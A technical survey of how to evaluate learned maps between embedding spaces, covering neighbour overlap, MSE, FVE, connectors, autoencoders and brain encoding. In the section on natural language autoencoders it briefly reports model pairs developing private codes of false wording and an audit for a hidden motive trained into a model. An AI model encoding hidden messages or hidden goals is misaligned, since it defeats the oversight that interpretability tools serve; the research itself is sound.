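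Babenko and colleagues also tried preserving squared distances, but large distances dominate that loss. If a distance of 10 comes out 10% too long, its square is off by 21 and the loss is 441. The same relative error in a distance of 1 gives a loss of 0.044, a ten-thousandth as much. They conclude that the method helps only when long distances matter, and not for close neighbours.

White and Singal choose the rounding levels separately for each vector, which preserves inner products better but makes compression slower. In a preliminary test, their method found more of the correct items than ordinary product quantisation did on the hardest 0.1% of inner-product searches. For searches by Euclidean distance, the two methods did about equally well.

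Compression starts from the full vector, so changing the loss can change which information is kept, but a learned map cannot recover information that its input lacks. Suppose the loss penalises errors in the inner products between pairs of different items. If the items' unpredictable parts are independent, the average of yᵢ · yⱼ given the two inputs is m(xᵢ) · m(xⱼ), so the map that minimises MSE also minimises this loss. With unlimited data and flexibility, the trade-off that Shahzad found would therefore disappear for inner products. In the (u, v) example, the map's predictions still lack v. A loss on squared distances would be lower if u were stretched by about 4%, which would make up for some of the missing distance but leave every neighbour list unchanged.

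Contrastive losses train for retrieval directly. They require each prediction to match its own target better than it matches the others:

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_i\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot g(y_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot g(y_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The number τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest competitors, and g is a second map, applied to the targets. With unlimited data, the best score for a candidate y is the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y), plus a term that depends only on x. Dividing by p(y) lowers the scores of targets that are common regardless of the input, much as CSLS lowers the scores of hubs. In the example, v has the same distribution for every input, so it cancels from the ratio and the best score depends only on u. A flexible enough g can remove v from the targets and make the lookups succeed, but this doesn't recover the neighbours that depended on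 v. Joulin and colleagues instead kept the targets fixed and trained the map on a version of CSLS.

Each contrastive training step needs other targets for comparison, and the loss does not fix the positions of the predictions. If a prediction's inner product is highest with its own target, lengthening the prediction lowers the loss, however long the target is. Many systems therefore set all the vectors to length 1. If g has changed the targets, the predictions are no longer in the original coordinates, and a program built for the original target vectors cannot use them.

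## Maps between images and text

Collell and Moens, whose experiment set neighbour overlap against mean squared error (MSE), trained maps between images and text in both directions on three sets of paired data:

- **ImageNet** supplied 9,251 words with more than 50 pictures each. The image vector for a word is the average over its pictures.
- **IAPR TC-12** has 20,000 photographs, each with a description of one to three sentences. They kept 2,000 for testing.
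- **Wikipedia** has 2,866 sections of articles, each with one picture. They kept 693 for testing.

The image vectors came from a late layer of two image classifiers, ResNet (2,048 numbers) and VGG-128 (128 numbers). The vectors for single words came from two standard sets of embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, and had 300 numbers each. The vectors for longer texts had 64 numbers and came from a small recurrent network trained to predict the items' labels.

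### Predictions that resemble their inputs

Collell and Moens fitted linear maps and neural networks with one hidden layer, mainly by minimising MSE. They then measured the predictions' overlap with the inputs and with the targets on test items, using cosine similarity and k = 10. These are the results for linear maps with ResNet features, and with GloVe for ImageNet:

| Data and direction | Overlap with inputs | Overlap with targets | Chance |
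|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, image to text | 0.681 | 0.262 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet, text to image | 0.379 | 0.241 | 0.005 |
| IAPR TC-12, image to text | 0.358 | 0.214 | 0.005 |
| IAPR TC-12, text to image | 0.480 | 0.200 | 0.005 |
| Wikipedia, image to text | 0.235 | 0.156 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia, text to image | 0.574 | 0.156 | 0.014 |

Given the sizes of the test sets, the chance level is 10/692 for Wikipedia and about 10/1,849 for ImageNet, where each test set was a fifth of the words.

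The predictions were closer to the inputs than to the targets in all 24 combinations of data, direction, features and map. Networks with three or five hidden layers narrowed the gap when mapping text to images on ImageNet. In four of the 48 comparisons for these networks, the predictions were closer to the targets, by at most 0.014. Collell and Moens point out that the gap narrowed because the overlap with the inputs fell, not because the overlap with the targets rose.

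Predictions also share more neighbours with the inputs than with the targets when the map is trained on cosine similarity or a max-margin loss instead of squared error. The max-margin loss requires an item's prediction to be closer to its target than the prediction for an item of another class is. With this loss, the predictions of the linear Wikipedia map from text to ResNet features shared 0.725 of their neighbours with the inputs and 0.151 with the targets.

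The evidence against MSE comes from the training curves. Even on the training data, MSE had to be close to zero before the overlap with the targets was reasonably large. On test data, where an error near zero is unrealistic, the overlap with the targets never exceeded the overlap with the inputs during training, so stopping at a different point would not have changed the result.

A supplement compares the raw inputs with the targets and reports an overlap "between 1.5 and 2.3", always lower than the overlap between predictions and targets. The measure cannot exceed 1, so these figures are in another unit. If they are neighbours out of ten, the overlap was already 0.15 to 0.23 before training, and training added little. If they are percentages, training raised the overlap roughly tenfold.

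Neither reading fits perfectly. Some Wikipedia predictions score only 0.143, which is not above 0.15. But no overlap in the paper or its supplement is below 0.133, which is surprisingly high for loosely related vectors with a chance level near 0.01. One possible cause is that the program counted each item among its own ten neighbours, although the paper's definition does not suggest this. Every score would then be at least 0.1, and the raw figures would have to be counts. For Wikipedia from text to image, the overlap among the other nine neighbours would be 0.527 with the inputs and 0.062 with the targets. The overlap with the inputs would still be larger, and the overlap with the targets would still be above chance but much weaker than it looks.

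### Untrained networks and random projections

In a second experiment, Collell and Moens passed word and image vectors through untrained networks, with random weights drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 and an output of 2,048 numbers. They correlated the cosine similarities of word pairs with people's ratings of how similar or related the words are. On MEN, a benchmark of word relatedness, the correlation for GloVe vectors was 0.801 before the mapping, 0.798 after a random linear map and 0.795 after a random network. Across all the benchmarks, the largest drop with cosine similarity was from 0.211 to 0.178.

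Random projections have this property for a simple reason. Let W be a matrix with m rows whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². Each coordinate of Wz then has mean 0 and variance σ²‖z‖², so

$$E\big[\lVert Wz\rVert^2\big]=m\sigma^2\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

Setting z to the difference between two items shows that every squared distance grows by the same factor on average. The relative error around that average is at most about √(2/m). With m = 2,048 outputs, that is 3% for a squared distance and 1.6% for a distance. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of outputs needed to keep all pairwise distances within a given percentage grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

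The error in each cosine is at most about 1/√m, or 0.02. If the cosines in a benchmark have a standard deviation of 0.2, this error lowers a correlation by about 0.5%. GloVe's correlation would fall from 0.801 to 0.797, very close to the measured 0.798.

The random network adds a hidden layer with the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. When the input vectors are long, most hidden values are close to −1 or 1, so the layer's output is little more than a set of signs. Two vectors at an angle θ get opposite signs on a random unit with probability about θ/π. The average product of their hidden values is therefore about 1 − 2θ/π, which falls steadily as the angle grows, so the layer preserves the order of the cosines but discards the vectors' lengths. This probably explains an odd result in the supplement, where the random network improved word2vec's score on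 MEN from 0.701 to 0.781 under Euclidean distance. Its score under cosine similarity was 0.782.

Collell and Moens offer a different explanation, continuity, which means that a network sends points that are close enough together to points that are close together. But continuity is too weak to protect neighbour lists. A map that stretches one direction a thousandfold is continuous and changes most nearest neighbours. For a linear map, the squared distance between two predictions is

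$$(x_i-x_j)^{\top}W^{\top}W\,(x_i-x_j),$$

and what matters is how evenly $W^{\top}W$ weights the input directions. With random weights it is a multiple of the identity matrix on average. Training gives more weight to the directions that help to predict the targets.

An untrained map is thus the right baseline for the overlap with the inputs. Collell and Moens report only correlations for it, and the overlap can't be inferred from these, because a 1.6% error in the distances can reorder many close neighbours while barely changing the correlation. Without the baseline overlap, we can't tell how far training moved the ImageNet predictions away from their inputs to give an overlap of 0.681.

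### Predicted image vectors and human judgements

The experiments grew out of a puzzling earlier result. In *Imagined Visual Representations as Multimodal Embeddings*, Collell, Zhang and Moens (2017) trained a map from GloVe vectors to the averaged VGG-128 image vectors of the same 9,251 words. On seven benchmarks of human similarity ratings, the predicted image vectors matched the ratings better than the real vectors that the map was trained to reproduce.

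The untrained networks of 2018 give a way to find out why. Both papers report the same scores for GloVe and for the real image vectors, so they evidently used the same word pairs, those in which both words have pictures:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Real image vectors | Trained network | Untrained network | GloVe (the input) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN (relatedness) | 795 | 0.593 | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.801 |
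| SemSim (similar meaning) | 5,238 | 0.534 | 0.732 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| VisSim (similar appearance) | 5,238 | 0.560 | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.606 |
| SimLex (similar meaning) | 261 | 0.406 | 0.451 | 0.369 | 0.371 |
| WordSim (mixed) | 63 | 0.448 | 0.534 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| SimVerb (verbs) | 41 | 0.235 | 0.513 | 0.313 | 0.320 |

GloVe vectors already beat the real image vectors on five of the six benchmarks, and a network that has never received an image does too, because it leaves GloVe's similarities almost intact. Beating the real vectors is therefore no evidence that a map has learned anything visual. Collell and colleagues found a hint of this in 2017. They trained a linear map for only two passes through the data, and it improved on GloVe in five benchmarks even though it predicted the image vectors less accurately than their mean would. They attributed the improvement to an artefact of scaling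 and smoothing.

In the slides for their 2018 talk, Collell and Moens wrote that vectors from an untrained network "do even better" than those from a trained one. This is true on MEN, SemSim and WordSim, but on the other three benchmarks the trained network beats the untrained one, the real image vectors and GloVe. SimVerb has too few pairs to be strong evidence, but VisSim has over 5,000, which people rated for how alike the two things look. The advantage also holds for pairs where at least one word had no pictures in the training data, with the trained network scoring 0.655 and GloVe 0.540. So training did add visual information, even though the predictions' neighbours still resembled those of the inputs.

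However, the trained network did worse than GloVe on the SimLex pairs without pictures for both words, which are mostly abstract, scoring 0.296 against GloVe's 0.429. *Language with Vision* (2022) reports a similar trade-off for word embeddings that combine text with images, where too much visual knowledge helps with concrete words but hurts with abstract ones.

Later encoders show the same advantage for text in matching human judgements. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test how well image features and embeddings of machine-written captions match people's ratings of the similarity between photographs. The best caption embeddings matched the ratings better than every set of visual features tested.

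### A failed map or an unpredictable target

Predictions are a function of the inputs, so they always resemble the inputs to some extent, and even the best possible map can produce the 2018 pattern. Suppose x and y are two noisy measurements of the same quantity, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. The prediction of y with the lowest MSE is 0.8x, the average y for a given x. It explains 64% of the variance and gives every item the same neighbours it had in the inputs. Among 1,000 items, however, only about 3% of an item's ten nearest neighbours in the predictions are also among its ten nearest in the targets. Predicting x from y gives the same result, so in both directions the predictions share more neighbours with the inputs than with the targets, as they did in the experiment.

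The figure of 0.03 comes from a general approximation. If the neighbour lists cover regions so small that the density of items hardly changes within them, then

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(f(X),Y)\approx\frac{k}{N-1}\,E\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid f(x))}{p(y)}\right].$$

The ratio is how much more likely the target becomes once the prediction is known. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, it averages 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 2.8 here, against a chance level of 0.01. No function of x can have a higher average ratio than x, so in a very dense gallery no map can do better than the raw inputs. The 2018 test sets were much less dense. With about 1,850 words in hundreds of dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are some way off, and a map can raise the overlap by dropping input directions unrelated to the targets. This is compatible with the supplement's finding that predictions were closer to the targets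 than the raw inputs were.

An overlap of 0.262 with the targets could therefore mean a poor map, or a good map from images that don't determine what GloVe records about a word. Telling these apart takes a ceiling as well as a chance level. *Prediction is not Explanation* provides both for maps from the word embeddings of BERT, a language model, to three tables of human-rated properties. For the ceiling, it uses the same regression method to predict each table from itself. The scores are overlaps at k = 10:

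| Target table | Random targets | Predicted from BERT | Predicted from itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (541 nouns) | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Buchanan (4,436 words) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Binder (534 words) | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The scores for random targets match k/(N − 1), where N is the number of words in the test set, a tenth of the total. For McRae, this is 10/53. The Buchanan map's raw score is about half the McRae map's, but the two maps cover almost the same share of the range from chance to ceiling, 62% and 60%. The Binder map has the highest raw score but covers 51% of its range.

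One control illustrates an unpredictable target by replacing each value in the McRae table with the difference in length between the word and the name of the property. Predicting this nonsense table from itself gives an overlap of 0.93, while predicting it from BERT's embeddings gives only 0.25. The regression can handle such a target, so the low overlap with BERT is due to information missing from the embeddings.

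Predicting a table from itself shows the limits of the method, such as a narrow middle layer or too few training examples, but not how much of the target a better method could extract from the same input. Testing that would require trying stronger maps and seeing whether the overlap keeps rising. In the 2018 study, going from one hidden layer to five changed the overlap with the targets by at most 0.01 in any combination trained on MSE and scored by cosine similarity. This suggests that the inputs, or the amount of training data, limit the overlap more than the form of the map does. Noise in the targets would also lower the highest achievable overlap. On ImageNet, this noise would be easy to measure by splitting each word's pictures into two halves, averaging each half, and computing the overlap between the two sets of averages.

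### Connectors in vision-language models

Many current systems that answer questions about pictures contain a learned map from images to text. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a connector converts them into vectors that a language model can process. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured the neighbour overlap between image vectors before and after the connectors of three such systems. They also used both sets of vectors to search a collection of bird photographs for other pictures of the same species:

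| System | Overlap before and after, k = 100 | Same species in top five, before | Same species in top five, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL's connector preserves almost none of the neighbourhoods among its inputs, yet search works more than twice as well on its outputs as on its inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because the image encoder continued training with the rest of the system, so the useful arrangement forms only after the connector. The degree of overlap with the inputs therefore doesn't show whether a connector has failed.

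Li and colleagues also trained networks to rebuild the original image vectors from the connector's output. The vectors were standardised, so a loss of 1 is no better than predicting the mean, if the reported loss is an average over coordinates, as seems likely from its size. On a standard set of captioned photographs, the loss was 0.087 for LLaVA and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. The improved search is hard to explain if Qwen2.5-VL's connector destroys nearly all the information in the image vectors, as one might conclude from its loss alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the connector lost the information or the network failed to recover it.

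*Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* (2024) compares the connector outputs of two LLaVA models, one trained in Chinese and one in German. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) showed that the outputs had a consistent structure in both models, regardless of the language model behind the connector. The image vectors mostly occupied a separate region from the text vectors. Both findings are consistent with a connector that preserves the arrangement of its inputs.

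*With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) adds a training penalty to preserve each encoder's neighbourhoods when mapping image and text vectors into a shared space. The reasoning is that the encoders learned these neighbourhoods from millions of examples or more, and a small number of image–text pairs should not overwrite them.

None of these studies repeats the 2018 comparison, which requires measuring how much the neighbourhoods of the same predictions overlap with those of both the inputs and the targets. A connector is trained on the language model's output, so it has no target vectors to compare with. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) comes closer by linearly mapping the vectors of image models to the word vectors of language models. It scores the maps by whether the right word is among the 1, 10 or 100 nearest, and includes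 a control in which each word's vector holds only its length and frequency. The control tests whether such superficial properties could explain a map's success, but retrieval scores don't show whether the predictions keep the neighbours of the inputs or those of the targets. It is still unknown whether better encoders have closed the gap that Collell and Moens found.

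## Judging reconstructed activations, translated embeddings and predicted brain responses

Most maps that researchers use to study the inside of a network or a brain have target vectors, unlike connectors. Researchers usually score reconstructed activations by fraction of variance explained (FVE), translated embeddings by cosine similarity and retrieval rank, and predicted brain activity by the accuracy of each predicted response.

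### Activations turned into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words and rebuilds the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, make one from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and outputs a vector. Training has two stages:

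1. Both copies learn from summaries that another model wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The reconstructor learns to reduce its squared error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

In the second stage, FVE grows roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

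All vectors have the same length in this system, so the squared error depends only on the cosine between activation and reconstruction, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. For vectors of length 1, the variance is 1 minus the squared length of their mean. If c is the average cosine, then

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{2(1-c)}{1-\lVert\bar y\rVert^2}.$$

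An FVE of 0.7 corresponds to a cosine of 0.85 if the activations average to zero, and to 0.97 if their mean has length 0.9. FVE is therefore easier to interpret than a raw cosine. But as the earlier examples showed, one map can keep all of its targets' neighbours while another with the same FVE keeps only a few.

### What a shuffled baseline adds

An independent researcher reproduced the method on Qwen2.5-7B and posted the results online. The verbaliser was trained only on layer 20, but the researcher applied it to all 28 layers, using 2,000 texts. Besides FVE, the post reports how often the true activation and its reconstruction matched within the top ten among 500 activations from the same layer. It also reports a shuffled baseline, which compares the reconstruction from one text's description with the activation from another text.

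From layer 10 to layer 25, FVE was positive, the cosine stayed above 0.50, and the top-ten share stayed above 40%, where chance is 2%. Outside that range, matched descriptions still beat shuffled ones at every layer except 0, 1 and 27. The reason this can happen when FVE is poor follows from expanding the squares. Averaged over random pairings,

$$\text{shuffled error}-\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)\cdot\big(y_i-\bar y\big),$$

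where $\bar f$ is the mean prediction. A constant offset raises both errors equally and cancels from the difference. In the four-point example, prediction (a), which shifts every point by 3, has a mean squared error (MSE) of 9 and a shuffled error of 11.92. Prediction (c), which moves two points by 0.2, has errors of 0.02 and 2.82. The gaps are 2.92 and 2.80, so the two predictions carry about the same amount of information about individual items, although their FVEs are −5.2 and 0.986.

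A positive FVE implies some agreement about individual items, because predictions unrelated to the targets cannot, on average, have a lower error than predicting the mean. The shuffled baseline is therefore most useful when FVE is zero or negative, or when the only other score is a cosine. Neither the shuffled baseline nor the top-ten share shows how specific the agreement is. If the 500 activations formed 50 topics of ten texts each, a description that identified only the topic could put the true activation in the top ten every time. Shuffling descriptions within each topic would be a stricter test.

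Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested specificity by editing the descriptions. The score subtracts the shuffled baseline from a centred cosine and rescales the result, so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share is probably higher, since in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score changed little when the text was paraphrased and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject of the text and very little on the details.

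In a toy setting where the true content was known, the verbaliser and reconstructor also developed private codes in all five standard runs: the verbaliser produced false wording that its own reconstructor had learned to decode. When an independently trained reconstructor was used instead, the share of these coded claims that affected the score fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own systems, because paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly.

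### Higher FVE and better descriptions

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their loss does not require descriptions to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They found that deleting true claims from a description increased the error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

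Squared error can also fail to reflect useful information. Suppose one description fits activations at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. The best single reconstruction is (0, 0) for both, with an expected squared error of 1, so distinguishing the two descriptions does not lower the loss. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) addresses this by modelling the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. On three families of models, this kept the descriptions as useful for predicting behaviour, and unsupported details increased more slowly.

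The evidence on whether longer training helps is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as FVE rose, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen found that unsupported details increased. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that results on all their tests improved early in training but that some got worse with extended training. FVE is also a poor guide to description quality across models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests. However, differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

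FVE can also stay almost the same when a model changes in a small but important way. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that NLAs lose little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model. If a change from fine-tuning accounts for 2% of the variance, a description that misses it completely lowers FVE by only about 0.02. A task with a known answer is a better test of usefulness. In one such task, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers had trained a hidden motive into a model. An AI auditor found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one.

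### Activations rebuilt from a few features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature and ideally corresponds to something a person can recognise. The input is also the target, and training minimises squared error while limiting the number or total size of the active features, so FVE is the natural score.

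Papers sometimes compute explained variance differently. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* divides the error by the mean squared length of the activations without subtracting their mean, and calls the result explained variance, as is customary. In this version, reproducing the mean raises the score. The four targets have a mean squared length of 4.02 and a variance of 1.46, so prediction (d), which puts every point at the mean, scores 1 − 1.46/4.02 = 0.64 instead of 0.

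As the earlier example of Qwen-2.5-7B showed, even the centred version can mislead when one direction dominates. Let w be the first principal component's share of the variance. Then

$$\mathrm{FVE}=w\,\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{first}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{rest}}.$$

Delisle and Tan found that w, the first component's share of the total variance, was between 70% and 99.9% in the middle layers of ten language models. It was this high because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so nearly all the unexplained variance was in the other components. The unexplained share of the variance in those components is therefore about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. This factor is about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. For GPT-2, where w is 97%, a fraction of variance explained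 (FVE) of 99.6% leaves about 14% of the variance in the other components unexplained.

The first component also makes the features unstable between training runs. Suppose an activation is (12, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. One autoencoder can rebuild it with a single feature (1, 0) at strength 12. Another can use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 10, and a third can use (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 7.5. All three have zero error. But removing one feature from the second solution leaves (6, 8) or (6, −8), which has a large error in a coordinate that should be zero. Such features therefore look very important when researchers remove them one at a time, even though another run would have learned different ones.

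Delisle and Tan count a feature as matched if its direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. They then added a penalty on the total strength of the features. In the example, the three solutions have total strengths of 12, 20 and 15, so the penalty favours the single aligned feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the matched share of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% but changed the reconstruction error outside the first component by less than 1%. That error therefore could not have been used to tell whether the important features were reproducible.

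The other remedy is to remove the first component before training and add it back to the output. This raised the share of the top 50 features that had a match to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, and cut the error in the remaining variance by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B. But only 44–68% of features across the whole dictionary had a match, so massive activations explain the instability of the top features better than that of ordinary ones.

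*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's apparently opposite result, because they also found a weak positive correlation between importance and stability across all features. The reversal they report occurs at the top of the ranking in models with a dominant component. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the subspaces spanned by unstable features recur between runs, even though the individual features do not.

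### Different features, similar geometry

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared several autoencoder designs for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They used optimal transport, which matches the members of two sets so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and found only weak agreement between the features' directions. Agreement between the features' activity on random text was slightly better. Agreement was strong when they looked only at points along one known structure, such as the activations for days of the week, which form a circle.

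This is possible because features can divide a circle in many ways. One autoencoder might have a feature for each day, while another might have overlapping features that each cover several days. The features don't match one to one, but in both autoencoders their combined activity can still place Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Comparing features one by one requires shared coordinates, as MSE does, while comparing positions along the circle depends on relations between items, as representational similarity analysis (RSA) does.

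Some of this agreement is expected, because most of the autoencoders explained 84–96% of the variance, so their reconstructions had to lie fairly near the same activations and therefore near one another. The agreement between the codes (the feature strengths) is more informative, but it was measured on chosen low-dimensional structures, where agreement is easier than on arbitrary text. Bhalla and colleagues also found that reconstructing a structure took many more features than it had dimensions, so a low error did not mean that a small, coherent group of features represented it.

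### Embeddings translated between models

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between two embedding models without any sentence embedded by both. Its loss combines several requirements:

- Another network should be unable to tell the translated vectors from real vectors of the target model.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original, with low squared error.
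- Encoding a vector into the shared space and decoding it into its own space should also return the original.
- Pairwise inner products should be consistent between the two spaces.

The loss never compares a translation with its true target, so training has to rely on structure that the two models share. If a translation has the same neighbours as its input, the overlap between those neighbours and the target's can be no higher than the overlap between the two models' own embeddings.

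Jha and colleagues tested the translations on new texts in batches of 8,192. They compared vec2vec with optimal transport, which had access to the candidate targets, and with using the original vectors unchanged. These are some of the results for translation into the embedding model E5:

| From | Method | Average cosine with the target | Target ranked first | Average rank of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
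| GTR | vec2vec | 0.83 | 84% | 2.88 |
| GTR | Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0% | 3,888 |
| Stella | vec2vec | 0.86 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stella | Optimal transport | 0.83 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stella | No translation | 0.38 | 99% | 1.03 |

A random order would give an average rank of about 4,096. The first two rows have the same cosine, but one method usually finds the right text and the other is close to random. In the last row, the cosine is less than half as high, but retrieval is almost perfect. Stella and E5 both build on the language model BERT, so their coordinates may be partly aligned.

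The cosine for optimal transport was 0.83 or 0.84 from every source model into E5, whether the average rank was 1 or 3,888. This would happen if all its outputs were close to the mean E5 vector, with only small differences in the direction of particular targets. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine with their mean equals the mean's length, which would therefore be about 0.83. The variance of the targets would then be 1 − 0.83² = 0.31. Scaled to length 1, vec2vec's translations from GTR have a squared error of 2(1 − 0.83) = 0.34, which gives an FVE of about −0.1. If this explanation is right, these translations are no closer to their targets than the mean is, even though they identify the correct text out of 8,192 in 84% of cases.

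The right baseline for a cosine is the cosine that the same map's predictions get after shuffling. The 0.83 from optimal transport cannot serve as chance level for vec2vec, because the two methods put their outputs in different parts of the space. When vec2vec ranks the correct target first, its output has a lower cosine with every other target, so its shuffled cosine is probably well below 0.83.

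Cosine also failed to show how well vec2vec worked on a different kind of text. Jha and colleagues applied the translators, trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, to 8,192 hospital records. For translations from GTR to E5, the cosine fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, but the average rank worsened from 2.88 to 1,414 and the share of targets ranked first dropped from 84% to 1%. Hospital records are very similar, so their embeddings probably lie close together, and an error of the same size puts many more wrong records ahead of the right one.

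### Similarities as coordinates

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid training a translator. They choose the same anchor items in both models and replace each vector with its list of cosines to the anchors:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(x,a_1),\,\cos(x,a_2),\,\dots,\,\cos(x,a_m)\big).$$

The fifth number in both models is the similarity to the fifth anchor. Similarities within each set now serve as shared coordinates, so even MSE can compare the two sets.

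Moschella and colleagues tested this on FastText and word2vec embeddings of about 20,000 English words, with 300 random anchors. The average cosine between a word's two vectors rose from 0.01 to 0.86. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, rose from 0 to 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. But the Jaccard similarity of the ten nearest neighbours was only 0.34 and 0.39 in the two directions, or between five and six shared neighbours out of ten.

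As with prediction (c), retrieval can succeed even when many neighbours differ. Moschella and colleagues attribute the unmatched neighbours to differences in meaning between the two models. The neighbour scores are far above the chance level, which is about 0.0005 for overlap among 20,000 words. The cosine of 0.86 is harder to judge because, if most cosines with the anchors are positive, even unrelated words have relative vectors that point in broadly the same direction. Only shuffling would show how much of the 0.86 is due to this.

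### Predicted brain responses

Neuroscientists can compare a network with the brain by applying RSA directly to the network's activations and the brain recordings, or by fitting a regression that predicts each voxel's response from the activations. Voxel-encoding RSA combines the two methods. The analyst fits the regression on some images, predicts the responses to others, and correlates the distances between the predicted responses with the distances between the measured ones.

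These scores can rank networks differently. Suppose the brain's response to an image consists of two voxels, u and v, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Network A represents the image as (10u, v). Network B represents it as (u, v + n), where n is independent noise with variance 0.25. Network C represents it as (u, v, 10w), where w is independent of the others, has variance 1 and does not affect the brain. With many images, and with RSA as the Pearson correlation of squared distances, the scores are:

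| Network | Regression, average variance explained per voxel | Direct RSA | RSA on the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (10u, v) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| B: (u, v + n) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| C: (u, v, 10w) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Regression ranks B last because B is the only network that lacks part of the information, but direct RSA ranks it first because it gives the two voxels nearly the same relative weight as the brain does. Fitting before applying RSA produces a ranking that agrees with regression, because the fit rescales A's coordinates and discards C's irrelevant one. With few images, the regression might not find the right weights, and C's score would fall.

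Regression and RSA on the predictions can also disagree, because averaging over voxels weights them equally, while distances give more weight to voxels with higher variance. Suppose one voxel has variance 4 and three others have variance 1, all independent. A map that predicts only the three low-variance voxels explains 75% of the variance per voxel on average, but RSA on its predictions is √(3/19) = 0.40. A map that predicts only the high-variance voxel explains 25% on average and has an RSA of √(16/19) = 0.92. If the high-variance voxel's extra variance is only noise, the first map is better, and standardising or noise-normalising the voxels before computing distances would show this.

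*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* uses direct RSA to compare 37 vision and language models with fMRI recordings of eight people who viewed thousands of photographs. It divides the cortex into 180 regions per hemisphere. The language models received captions instead of the photographs. Vision models matched early visual areas and a region on the underside of the brain that responds to scenes. Language models that predict the next word scored near or below zero in those areas, but scored higher than the vision models in a region on the side of the brain that responds to bodies and movement.

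The language models may contain the relevant information even if their direct RSA score is near zero. Network C has a direct RSA of 0.01 but predicts both voxels perfectly. The paper attributes the mismatch to features that the language models do not emphasise. It also notes that earlier studies found a match in the lower region with language models trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. A regression could test whether the next-word models contain the same information but give it less weight.

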